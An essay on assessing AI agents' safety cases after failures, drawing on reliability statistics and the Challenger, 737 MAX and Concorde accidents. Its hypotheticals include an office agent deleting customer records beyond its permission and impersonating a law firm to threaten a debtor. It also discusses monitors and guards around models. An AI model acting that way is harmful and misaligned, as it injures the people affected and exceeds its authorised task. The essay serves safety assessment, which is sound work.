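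Budgets are also open to abuse. A developer could list 50 types of failure, allow each once per 100 million sessions, and then describe 50 failures in that many sessions as expected. To prevent this, the budgets for all types must add up to no more than the total in the rate claim.

A failure within the budget still has a cause, and the cause may matter more than the number of failures. If the agent deleted records through the backup tool only once in 90 million sessions, that may be because few customers had the tool switched on. An engineer who knows this can foresee that the old rate would be a poor guide if the developer switched the tool on for everyone.

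### Writing the doubts into the case

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in writing a safety case. They were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they now want authors to record their doubts as well as their reasons. A *defeater* is a claim that expresses doubt about part of the argument, for instance that some tools can delete records without calling the permission check. Before the case is finished, the developer must either refute the defeater with a further argument or accept it as a residual risk. The defeater can stay in the document so later reviewers can see that somebody has considered it.

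Bloomfield and Rushby say the finished argument should be *indefeasible*, meaning that the people judging it can't conceive of any new information that would change their minds. A failure may be such information, and the recorded defeaters help show what it changes. If the developer had considered the cause of the failure and refuted it, the refutation was wrong, and every claim that relied on it has lost its support. If the developer had accepted the cause as a residual risk, the case can survive, provided such failures are no more frequent than it allowed.

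The problem is worse if nobody had recorded the doubt. It is easy to add now, but the people who missed it also looked for doubts about the rest of the argument, and they may have missed others. A reviewer therefore has reason to reopen parts of the case that have nothing to do with deletion.

The fault may be in the safety requirements rather than the software. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the accidents to requirements that didn't deal adequately with every hazard. A programmer who patches the code after such an accident may leave the mistake in the requirements uncorrected.

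### How much testing a repaired system needs

After the developer repairs the fault, someone has to decide whether the original risk claim can be reinstated. Littlewood and Wright (1997) took up this question in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* because of a real reactor. Its main protection system, which had to shut the reactor down safely in an emergency, relied on software. The utility offered to use statistical testing to show the regulator that the system would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The target was fairly modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup system without software.

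A simulator would generate demands like those in real operation, and the system had to handle all of them correctly. Littlewood and Wright assume that demands are independent and start from a uniform prior, on which every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* demands without a failure, the probability that the system meets a limit of *p*₀ is

1 − (1 − *p*₀)^(*n* + 1).

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this reaches 99% at 4,602 demands. The ordinary frequentist calculation gives 4,603.

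If the system fails during the test, the utility must find and remove the fault, because no regulator would license a protection system with a known fault. Some people proposed treating the repaired system as new and giving it the same test again. They thought this was conservative because the system would get no credit for the demands it had handled before the failure.

Littlewood and Wright show that repeating the same test after a failure is not always conservative, because it ignores the failure. A failure early in the test suggests that the system is less reliable than expected, and perhaps that its builders are less capable or the problem is harder. Repeating the test indefinitely also guarantees a pass eventually, even if nobody repairs anything. A system that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing each time, so it has about a 63% chance of passing at least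 once in 100 attempts.

They instead calculate how much clean operation would outweigh the failure. With one failure among *N* demands, the probability that the system meets the limit is

1 − (1 − *p*₀)^(*N* + 1) − (*N* + 1) × *p*₀ × (1 − *p*₀)^*N*,

which reaches 99% when *N* is 6,635. The result doesn't depend on when the failure happened. To find how many more demands the repaired system must handle without a failure, one subtracts the number already run.

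| First failure on demand | Further failure-free demands required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

Repeating the original test is therefore too short if the failure came before demand 2,033 and longer than necessary if it came later. If the failure came on the last demand, the earlier failure-free operation is still strong evidence, so the repaired system needs less than half as many demands as the original test.

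Each further failure raises the total number of demands the system must run. Suppose the first failure comes on demand 1,200, so the repaired system needs 5,435 more (the paper misprints this as 5,335), and it fails again after 2,500 of them. With two failures, the required total is 8,402. The system has run 3,700, so the next test is 4,702 demands long. This process may never end, which Littlewood and Wright consider right, since some systems may never become acceptable.

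The rule needs care if testers don't run the demands in random order. The reactor testers found it convenient to run all the demands of one kind together, such as those involving a broken pipe. They had to finish the whole set even after a failure, because an early failure might only mean that they had started with the hardest kind. The same would apply to an AI developer that tests one category of harmful request at a time.

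### A requirement about future demands

Littlewood and Wright think the reactor had the wrong kind of target. Being 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, and the target doesn't limit how much higher. The public wants to know how likely the system is to get through its next period of operation without failing.

They therefore consider a requirement of the form "the next *m* demands will all succeed with at least a stated probability." With the same prior, the probability after *n* demands without a failure is

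(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

After 4,602 demands without a failure, the chance that the next 46 will all succeed is 99%, so this requirement starts with the same test as the old one, but the two differ greatly after a failure. One failure roughly squares the chance of 46 successes, and the total number of demands must about double, to 9,229, to bring that chance back up to 99%.

| First failure on demand | To be 99% confident of a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 | For a 99% chance that the next 46 demands succeed |
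|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 more | 9,228 more |
| 1,000 | 5,635 more | 8,229 more |
| 4,602 | 2,033 more | 4,627 more |

Under the requirement about future demands, the test after a failure is always longer than the original 4,602 demands, even if the failure came on the last one. The increase is larger when the requirement covers more future demands. If it covers the next 1,000, and the original test is again 4,602 demands, a failure on the last demand means testing another 5,079.

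The two requirements differ because the expected failure probability can rise while the 99% bound stays the same. After 4,602 demands without a failure, the expected probability is about 1 in 4,600. After 6,635 demands with one failure, it is about 1 in 3,300, although the assessor is still 99% confident that the true probability is below 1 in 1,000. After 9,229 demands with one failure, the expected probability is again about 1 in 4,600.

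Littlewood and Wright recommend the stricter requirement for safety-critical systems. A regulator who adopts it never treats a failure as harmless, no matter how long the system had run before it.

### What the repair itself is worth

All these numbers are calculated with the same failure probability before and after the repair, which seems harsh on an engineer who has found and removed the fault.

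Littlewood and Wright reply that nobody knows how much the fault contributed to the system's chance of failure. The little evidence available suggested that faults in the same software can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, and that many are tiny. If the one just removed was tiny, the system is hardly safer than before. The failure doesn't show that the fault was large, because a system with many tiny faults will also eventually fail through one of them.

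A repair can also make a system worse. Testers would probably notice if the old fault were still there, but an engineer may have introduced a much larger one. Concern about bad repairs was the original reason for treating a repaired system as new, but Littlewood and Wright admit that their method doesn't allow for them and leave the modelling problem to others. Their rules are therefore optimistic if a repair has made the system worse, though they are cautious if it has worked.

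Under their calculation for continuously running systems, the office agent's developer would need about 461 million sessions without a failure, or 664 million with one, to be 99% confident that the agent's failure rate is below 1 in 100 million. At a million sessions a day, that would take 15 months or nearly two years. Few developers would leave an AI agent unchanged for that long, so they also need to know how an update affects the session count.

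### Whether operation before the update still counts

In strict statistics, a record of safe operation doesn't carry over to software that has been repaired. Software must stay exactly the same throughout the period of use that supports a claim, according to a textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*. Programs contain many sharp choice points, so even a slight change in use can change their behaviour completely. In December 2025, Chambers extended this to AI, writing that a change to one parameter in a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. His example was a worldwide Cloudflare outage in July 2019, which a single bad firewall rule had caused. In the mailing-list discussion that Chambers joined, Koopman had made the milder point that every software update *potentially* invalidates earlier experience.

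Strigini agreed in the same discussion that systems hardly ever stay the same, but still found it useful to calculate as if they did. For example, a developer with only 10 million sessions can't establish a failure rate of 1 in 100 million from those sessions alone, even assuming that no update mattered.

Discarding all earlier experience seems wasteful, though. If an agent has run for years and the developer adds one safeguard, most people would trust the new version more than a product nobody had used. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to work out when this trust is justified. The condition, called *unconditional improvement*, is that the assessor's confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one does not depend on how safe the old one really was.

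Suppose an auditor is 95% confident of this for an update to the office agent. As the old version's failure-free record grows, the auditor's confidence that the new version meets its target rises towards 95%, but can't go higher until the new version has a record of its own. Even if the old record were endless, and the auditor thought the true failure rate might be as low as 1 in 10 billion, another 100 million clean sessions with the new version would only raise the guaranteed confidence to about 98%. These results are for versions that have never failed, so an auditor has less reason for confidence in an agent that has just deleted a customer's records.

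The condition is more demanding than it may look, because an auditor might believe that updates usually improve safety without being able to say that this holds equally for very safe and very unsafe versions. In the worst case, the harmful updates are the ones made to very safe versions. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues show that a longer clean record for the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one, because it is evidence that the old version was very safe and that the update might therefore have made it worse.

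*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) found that starting from the old version's estimate and updating it with tests of the new version is too optimistic, even for an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse. A repair could turn an obviously dangerous system into a less obviously dangerous one. Suppose the old agent might have failed once per 1,000 sessions, and the new one might fail once per 100,000. A clean run of 10,000 sessions would almost rule out the old rate but would be only weak evidence against the new one. The tests therefore justify less confidence than they would if the old estimate still applied.

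A later paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), describes further work of this kind, which finds that operating data from before a change can strengthen a claim when there is little data from after it. Earlier operation can therefore count, but the developer has to justify how much, and the justification depends on the kind of change.

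The clearest case is a repair that adds an independent monitor able to block the system's actions. If the monitor works as designed, the new system can fail only where the old one would have failed. An external check on deletions might meet this condition. Retraining the model is much harder to defend, because the retrained agent might fail in sessions that the old one handled well.

### Looking for the fault in a trained network

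The backup tool was an easy case because the fault was in ordinary software around the model. Suppose instead that the customer wrote "clear out the old entries," and the model interpreted this as permission to delete everything from before last year. The request was valid, so the permission check let it through. No line of code is wrong, so the investigators have to explain why the network interpreted the sentence that way.

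According to Bloomfield and Rushby, assurance for software normally depends on understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Evaluators instead test the model from outside, with random tests or by having people try to make it misbehave, but Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give very low confidence. An observed failure does reveal a fault, in the sense that something about the network produces the failure under some conditions. But investigators may be unable to identify those conditions, or to remove the fault without changing anything else.

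They can vary the customer's sentence and see when the agent deletes too much. This gives them a description of the fault in human terms, which may not match what the network responds to. Koopman, Kane and Black imagine a self-driving car whose network has learned from accidental patterns in its training data that shirt colour predicts whether a pedestrian will step into the road. A tester who thinks in terms of weather and body size would not vary shirt colour. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that the same bias affects people who explain why a car failed and then claim to have fixed it.

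The developer would probably retrain the model on examples like the one that failed and check that it handles them. Passing that check is weak evidence that the fault has been repaired. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) write that a system that passes its tests is free of the bugs those tests can find. The model may still fail on inputs that differ slightly from the tested ones. It may also have learned the answers to a fixed test, so the developer should keep some examples out of training and vary them in new ways.

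Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to the failure, because the network uses many of the same parameters for different tasks. A repair that introduces a larger fault, a danger Littlewood and Wright did not model, is therefore a more serious possibility here than it was for the reactor. Testing only the repaired behaviour would not reveal such a fault, so the developer would have to repeat its other safety tests as well. Even those tests would reveal only the kinds of fault they were designed to find.

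Some developers deal with risks only by adjusting the model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples). Bloomfield and Rushby say this "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". They prefer to put a separate guard around the model, simple enough for engineers to understand and test thoroughly. This works best where checking an action is much easier than choosing it. For example, a guard can require a second confirmation before any large deletion without inferring what the customer meant. It would be much harder to build one that recognises subtly bad advice.

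For some AI failures, the engineers' approach works as well as it does for aircraft, and the developer can identify a fault and show that it is gone. For failures inside the network, a developer's claim to have found and fixed the cause is usually a hypothesis, and the safety case should present it as one.

### The hundredth special case

A statistician would object more generally that this view makes the risk claim impossible to refute. After every failure, the developer can find a cause, repair it and announce, perhaps correctly, that this particular failure can't happen again. The system then has no known faults, so no failure ever counts against its current version.

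This would do little harm if a system had only a few faults. Suppose each fault produces failures independently at a constant rate, and the developer removes it perfectly the first time it does so. A fault with rate *L* survives *n* sessions undetected with probability e^(−*nL*), so it contributes *L* × e^(−*nL*) to the expected failure rate afterwards. This is never more than 1/(*en*), because large faults show themselves quickly and small ones don't contribute much. If there are *k* faults, the expected rate after *n* sessions is at most

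*k*/(*en*).

If a system has two faults, running it for 100 million sessions and repairing the faults that appear would guarantee an expected failure rate below 1 in 100 million. With 1,000 faults, the same guarantee would take about 37 billion sessions.

Now suppose the office agent has a million faults, each of which causes a failure once per trillion sessions. Together they cause one failure per million sessions, a hundred times the claimed limit. In 100 million sessions the developer would see about 100 failures, each with a different cause. Repairing all of those faults perfectly would reduce the failure rate by one part in 10,000. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns of this danger for self-driving cars, which may encounter too many kinds of rare surprises for a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing to work.

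Engineers can reply that a proper explanation makes predictions. If the backup tool really caused the deletion, anyone should be able to reproduce the failure in the old version, and no deletion should happen the same way after the repair. The developer can monitor this with an indicator whose threshold is zero, so that a single recurrence falsifies the claim that the repair worked. An explanation such as "the model misunderstood an unusual request" predicts almost nothing, so a regulator shouldn't accept it as a root cause.

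They can also monitor the repair process. Ratiu and colleagues propose *meta-indicators*, which measure whether the other indicators work. One of them records every loss that occurs without any violation lower down in the safety case. If a developer had 100 unrelated failures and its indicators gave no warning of any of them, this meta-indicator would record all 100. Even if the developer could explain each one, it might still have to give up its claim that it understood the system's hazards.

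The statistician would keep counting, which is consistent with the engineers' position. Under Littlewood and Wright's stricter rule, each failure adds about 4,600 demands to the reactor's total, regardless of what the engineers found or how well they repaired it. To get credit for the repair, they have to show how much of the risk came from the fault they removed.

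## Whether a failure nobody specified in advance can count

The office agent's developer had listed the deletion of a customer's records as a serious failure, so nobody disputed that it counted when it happened. But AI systems often fail in ways nobody listed. Suppose in session 100,000 a customer asks the agent to chase a late invoice, and the agent emails the debtor in the name of a nonexistent law firm and threatens to sue. The developer's list covers deletions, leaks and unauthorised payments, but not impersonation.

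Anyone who describes this email in enough detail can make it look almost impossible, as with a lottery draw. Developers can also gain from narrow descriptions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. The company tried to present this as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen, and with every detail included, it may well have been one. Koopman and Widen object more generally that the car moved before locating an injured person it had just struck, which could easily happen again.

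### The same email under four rules

A significance tester needs an event that somebody specified in advance or that is simple to describe. "The agent pretended to be a lawyer" is simple, but there may be 500 misdeeds that one could describe as briefly. To keep the chance of a false alarm from any of them below 1 in 1,000, the tester has to require that each had a probability below 1 in 500,000. The risk claim covers only the listed failures, so it gives no probability for impersonation, and the tester can't calculate a p-value. If the developer's list had ended with "or any other event of similar harm", it would have specified the email in advance, if only broadly, and the email's p-value would be 0.001, the same as for a deletion.

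Bettors are stricter about failures nobody specified in advance. The Skeptic who divided a stake over three failure rates had 0.76 units left just before session 100,000. A deletion would have turned this into 156 units, but the email leaves it at 0.76 because Skeptic had not bet on impersonation. Skeptic can ask the developer for odds on impersonation from now on, but can't profit until the agent does it again to a second debtor.

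A Bayesian needs only the probability of the email under each hypothesis, regardless of when anyone first thought of such a failure. Suppose an agent with a sound safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of impersonating somebody within 100,000 sessions, and an agent whose developer misjudged its behaviour has a 1 in 100 chance. The Bayes factor is 100, so an auditor who had put the probability of such a misjudgement at 1% now puts it at about 50%. If only one impersonation in a thousand would concern an invoice of that size under either hypothesis, both probabilities fall by a factor of a thousand and their ratio is still 100.

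The auditor chose the figure of 1 in 100 after reading the email, when impersonation no longer seemed far-fetched. If the figure were 1 in 1,000, the Bayes factor would be 10 and the probability of a misjudgement only 9%. A regulator can check for hindsight bias by asking for the same estimates from people who know the system but haven't heard about the email.

An engineer can conclude from the email that the hazard analysis was incomplete, without estimating any probabilities. Perhaps no part failed. The email tool sent an email, and the permission check correctly found that the customer had asked for one. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that a growing number of losses come from interactions between parts that each work as intended. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that safety performance indicators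 can help find such gaps in a hazard analysis.

Any list of what an office agent might do wrong will be incomplete, so how much is missing matters more than whether anything is. Minor incidents give some idea of how much. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised an estimate that divides the number of kinds of incident seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If the agent has had 40 minor incidents and 10 of them were the only one of their kind, there is about a 25% chance that the next will be of a new kind.

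The bettors seem right about the number, and the engineers seem right about the safety case. The email doesn't show that listed failures happen more often than once per 100 million sessions. But the developer wanted to conclude that the agent was acceptably safe, which follows only if the list includes every harm that matters. The email contradicts that assumption whether or not anyone predicted it.

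### Four thousand claims at once

Cournot explained in 1843 why people who test probabilities should be strict about what they specified and when. Statisticians were comparing the ratio of boys to girls between legitimate and illegitimate births, then between town and country, and they could go on to compare it by birth order, season or the parents' religion. With enough groupings, chance alone will produce a striking difference somewhere. Cournot adds that the other groupings usually "leave no trace", so the public cannot judge the one that reaches it (translated in Shafer, 2026, *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking*).

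Safety claims attract attention in the same way, when they fail. Imagine 20 models with 200 published risk claims each, all of them true, and each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an apparent refutation. If the claims are independent, the probability of at least one refutation is

1 − 0.999^4,000 ≈ 98%,

and the expected number is four. A newspaper could run a story about each.

Shafer's rule is that someone who makes several bets against the same forecaster, each with its own stake, must add up the final capital from all of them and divide it by the total staked. A critic who stakes one unit against each of the 4,000 claims and wins once collects 1,000 units, for a score of 0.25. The critic would need 80 refutations to reach a score of 20.

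The rule covers bets against one forecaster or against closely related theories. If each of the 20 models came from a different company, the critic could keep separate accounts and report a score of 1,000/200 = 5 against one company, which might merit attention on Shafer's scale. An honest report would also mention that the critic lost the whole stake against each of the other 19.

Adding up the stakes works even if the claims aren't independent, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are related. According to *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020), averaging is essentially the best way to combine e-values that may depend on each other, as long as the method treats them all alike. Dependent p-values are much harder to combine. The 98% figure does assume independence. If all 200 claims about a model were either refuted together or not at all, the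 chance of any refutation would be only about 2%.

### Relying on one claim out of 4,000

Suppose a hospital uses one of the models and relies on one claim, that the model sends a patient's record to the wrong person at most once per 100 million sessions. An early failure then appears to refute the claim. People disagree about whether the hospital should take the other 3,999 into account.

Rubin's argument in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (2024) suggests that a failure need not be specified in advance to count. Running more tests raises the chance that at least one of them rejects a true claim, but the chance for each test stays the same. Correcting for the number of tests therefore makes sense only for someone who wants to conclude that at least one of the claims is false. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) goes further, arguing that a researcher who picks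 out one significant correlation from 100 needs no correction, even without disclosing the other 99.

Correcting for the number of claims would also make a false claim harder to refute. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 4,000 claims at 1 in 1,000, the hospital would have to require a p-value below 1 in 4 million. The model's first failure would then count against a claim only if it came within the first 25 sessions. A developer could make any one claim almost impossible to refute by publishing thousands of others.

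On the other side, the economist Francis Edgeworth admitted in 1887 that there was "something paradoxical" in Cournot's view but thought it right. He cited the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who had noticed that the digit seven is oddly rare among the first 608 digits of π. The odds against such a deviation were about 45 to 1 for a digit chosen beforehand, but Edgeworth put the odds at about 5 to 1 because De Morgan had picked the most deviant of the ten digits. Someone who hears about a safety claim only because it failed is in De Morgan's position, and if all 4,000 claims are true, every refutation in the newspapers is a false alarm.

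A calculation helps show what is right in each position. Suppose 1% of the claims are false, and tests refute half of the false claims and about one in 1,000 of the true ones. Testing 4,000 claims will then produce about 20 correct refutations and four false alarms, so five out of six refuted claims will be false. With 400 claims, the expected numbers are 2 and 0.4, and the proportion is the same. But if only 0.1% of the 4,000 claims are false, the tests will produce about two correct refutations and four false alarms, so only one in three refuted claims will be false.

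So the hospital can ignore how many other claims there are, as Rubin says. But it should care how often such claims prove false, and the other 3,999 are good evidence about that. A journalist who wants to show that developers' claims are unreliable needs the full count.

Two records would settle most disputes of this kind. A contract dated before the failure shows which claim the hospital relied on, and a public register of every claim tested, including those that passed, shows how many there were. A regulator that publishes revised failure rates only for the refuted claims must also correct for having chosen those claims by their results. *More powerful multiple testing under dependence via randomization* (2023) describes methods for this correction that limit the expected share of published confidence intervals that miss the true value.

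### Failures with a common cause

Software failures often come in clusters, and Salako and Zhao give several reasons. Inputs that trigger a fault tend to lie close together, so a system that receives one soon receives others. A first failure can corrupt the software's internal state, and operating conditions can become steadily harder. With AI agents, every copy of a model also has the same defects, and a user who finds a trick that works can repeat it. Outside events can also cause clusters of failures. Koopman and Widen mention robotaxis that were stranded together after a concert overloaded the mobile network, although the concert wasn't on their street.

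Suppose the office agent has 20 serious failures in its first 100 million sessions, where the claimed limit implies an expected number of one. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least 20 at that limit is about 1.6 in 10^19. If one user caused all 20 by repeating the same trick, they count as one incident, and the probability of at least one incident is 63%. The developer still has to answer for all 20 failures, even though they provide only one piece of evidence about the long-run rate.

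Clustering also makes a clean record less reassuring. An agent that fails ten times as often as its developer claims, but in bursts of 100 that occur once per billion sessions, has a 90% chance of completing 100 million sessions without a failure. If its failures were independent, that chance would be about 1 in 22,000. Because the first failure in a burst will be followed by 99 more, even someone who still believes the developer's claim has good reason to halt the agent at once.

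Investigators can find out which kind of failure they have by rerunning the failed session on fresh copies of the model, first with the same input and then with small variations. If nearly all the copies fail, they share a defect. The logs should also show whether the failures came from one account or followed one update.

### Failures that nobody sees or reports

A debtor who believes the fake law firm's threat may pay, and the developer will never hear of it. Staff may also keep quiet about failures. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* cites cultural assessments of the Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. All of them found that the organisation discouraged people from reporting safety problems upward. Other failures can't be seen in any single session. Koopman and Kane note in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators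 (SPIs)* that some violations may show up only in retrospect, across a whole fleet.

If one failure in five is reported, the best guess after a single report is that about five failures have occurred, four of them unseen. The developer's limit of one failure per 100 million sessions includes unreported failures, so reports should arrive at most once per 500 million sessions.

| First reported failure at session | P-value if every failure comes to light | P-value if one in five does |
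|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| 5 million | 0.049 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 0.63 | 0.18 |

Under-reporting therefore makes a known failure stronger evidence against the claim and a clean record weaker evidence for it. By Littlewood and Wright's calculation, supporting the claim about the agent with 99% confidence required about 461 million failure-free sessions. If four in five failures go unreported, it requires about 2.3 billion sessions without a reported failure.

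Publicity can also make an agent seem to be failing more often when it isn't. Once the first case is in the news, customers start looking for others. If the share of failures that get reported rises from 20% to 80%, the number of reports quadruples even if the number of failures stays the same.

Testers can measure the share of failures that monitoring catches directly, by planting known failures and counting how many it finds. They can also estimate it by comparing monitoring with another source, such as customer reports. Suppose monitoring finds 12 failures and customers report 10, with four on both lists. Monitoring caught 40% of the failures that customers reported. If it caught the same share of all failures, the total is about 30, and the two lists together contain only 18 of them. This estimate assumes that the two sources notice failures independently. If both tend to notice the same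 obvious ones, the true total is higher.

### Whether the event falls under the claim

San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, but nobody definitively showed that any of them had injured anyone. Koopman and Widen compare how safety standards would treat such events. Under ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, harm means injury to people, so a delayed fire engine isn't harm in itself. UL 4600 also counts damage to property and the environment.

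ISO 26262 also ties hazards to malfunctions, which it defines by what the designers intended. One driving system rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour because its manufacturer had programmed it to. That behavior is hard to call a malfunction, but it led to a recall for safety defects.

The office agent could easily cause a similar dispute. Suppose that in session 100,000 it moves a customer's records to an archive where nobody can find them for a week. The developer listed "deleting a customer's records without permission", and it isn't clear whether this counts. The auditor who began with a 1% probability of a flaw would raise it to 79% if the event counts and lower it to 0.4% if it doesn't. If the auditor thinks there is a 60% chance that it counts, the probability should be about 48% for now.

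Both the developer and its critics can gain by changing what counts as a failure. If a developer dismisses nine failures out of ten as user error, its limit of one failure per 100 million sessions in effect permits one per 10 million. A critic might stretch "deleting" to include any unwanted change to a record. But if such changes are ten times as common as deletions even in an agent that meets its limit, the critic must allow for ten times as many events. A first event at 1 million sessions then has a p-value of 0.095 instead of 0.01.

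Defining failure before release prevents much of the bias in deciding later whether an event counts. To reduce the remaining bias, a regulator could ask several people to classify the event without telling them how many sessions preceded it or which company made the agent. They should classify it alongside a batch of older, routine incidents. If they can't agree on the routine incidents either, the definition is too vague to support a claim about how often such failures happen.

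## What past accidents showed about claims of very small risk

A developer can call a failure bad luck even when everyone agrees that it counts. How plausible that excuse is depends partly on how often it has been true before. In a few well-known accidents, investigators recorded enough to compare the claimed risk with what happened.

### A shuttle lost on the 25th flight

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission of inquiry, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely they had thought such a loss was. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports answers from about 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day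 for 300 years and expected to lose one.

| Risk of loss per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 0.025% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 22% |

The loss was about 890 times as probable under the engineers' figure as under the managers'. Someone who had been 99% confident in the managers' figure and 1% confident in the engineers' should have been only 10% confident in the managers' figure after the loss.

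Feynman gathered these opinions after the accident, so hindsight may have made some engineers gloomier. But older evidence also supported their views. The officer in charge of safety at the launch range had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's boosters, had failed. Feynman thought a mature design might fail once in 50 flights, and that great care might bring this slightly below 1 in 100. Each shuttle had two boosters, which doubles the risk. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. For a manned vehicle, they had written in 1985, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost the shuttle on two of them, or about one in 68.

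The accident began at a joint in one of the boosters, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed it. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* how their managers first agreed with them, then overruled them after NASA officials objected.

Hot gas had eroded the space shuttle's booster seals on flights before the Challenger accident. In one case it burned through a third of a seal's radius. Because a test seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman answered that the seals weren't designed to erode at all. He argued that any erosion showed that nobody fully understood the joint, so the next flight could be much worse. An engineer who had set a safety performance indicator for the seals, with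 a threshold of zero erosion, would have given up the claim that they were safe before the accident. After it, NASA redesigned the joint and didn't fly a shuttle again until September 1988.

### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX belonging to Lion Air crashed off Indonesia. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, so a program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed it down. In its safety argument, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct such a malfunction, but it had evidence that they might not. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as "catastrophic". The committee found no sign that Boeing had shared this with the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator.

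Within days of the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. It also decided that Boeing would have to change MCAS and expected the new software by July 2019. On 3 December, FAA staff completed a risk analysis in which they assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. They forecast that, even with the directive in force, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its life if Boeing didn't change the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. At a hearing a year later, its head defended this decision by saying the agency had believed the directive was enough, Aerospace America reported.

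The forecast of 15 crashes covered an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, or one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Only a few hundred of the aircraft existed, so at that rate the chance of another crash before the July deadline was between 2% and 3%. This makes the FAA's decision easier to defend than the total of 15 crashes suggests, but a 2% chance of killing everyone aboard an airliner is still a large risk to accept while waiting for a software update.

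The second crash came much sooner, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people, according to FlightGlobal. Between the two crashes, the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387 and flew only about 110 aircraft-years. At the rate the FAA's staff had forecast, the chance of a crash in that time was about 1.2%.

The second crash was therefore strong evidence against the FAA's own estimate, and the assumption about pilots is the most likely source of the error. If half of pilots, rather than one in 100, would have failed to react properly, the chance of a crash in those months would have been about 45%. The House committee also thought the assumption was far too optimistic.

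By 12 March, regulators in China, Britain, France, Australia and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. That evening, the FAA said it still had no basis for doing so. The next morning, Boeing showed FAA officials how similar the two flight paths were, and evidence from the wreckage that the flaps had been up, as they must be for MCAS to operate. The FAA then grounded the aircraft too. It had waited for signs of a common fault, while the other regulators acted after two new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months.

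Before the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, a senior FAA official described the first to members of Congress as a "one-off". An FAA office also drafted a review of the FAA's approval of MCAS, which found that Boeing had broken no rules. The safety argument had passed every required check and was still wrong, so a regulator can't assume an approved argument is sound.

### Concorde after 24 years without a fatal crash

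Concorde, the supersonic airliner, began carrying passengers on 21 January 1976, according to AirlineRatings' *Twenty Years Since Concorde Last Flew*. On 25 July 2000, an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of metal while taking off from Paris. A tyre burst, rubber struck the underside of the wing, and fuel poured out of a tank and caught fire. All 109 people on board and four people on the ground died.

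Before the crash, Concorde's fatal accident rate was zero. AirSafe Journal then put it at 12.5 per million flights, the highest of any airliner on its list. One crash at that rate implies about 80,000 flights. Concorde had flown far less than any other type listed, and AirSafe Journal raised the question of whether the comparison was fair. One crash in 80,000 flights is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between 1 in 3 million and 1 in 14,000. An airliner with a true rate of one crash per million flights would have a nearly 8% chance of at least one crash in 80,000 flights, so anyone who knew only the number of flights could reasonably have blamed bad luck.

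*Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse*, the report by France's air accident bureau (BEA), lists 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres on Concorde, about one per 1,400 flights. Twelve had damaged the wings or fuel tanks, including six in which a tank was pierced. None had caused a fire.

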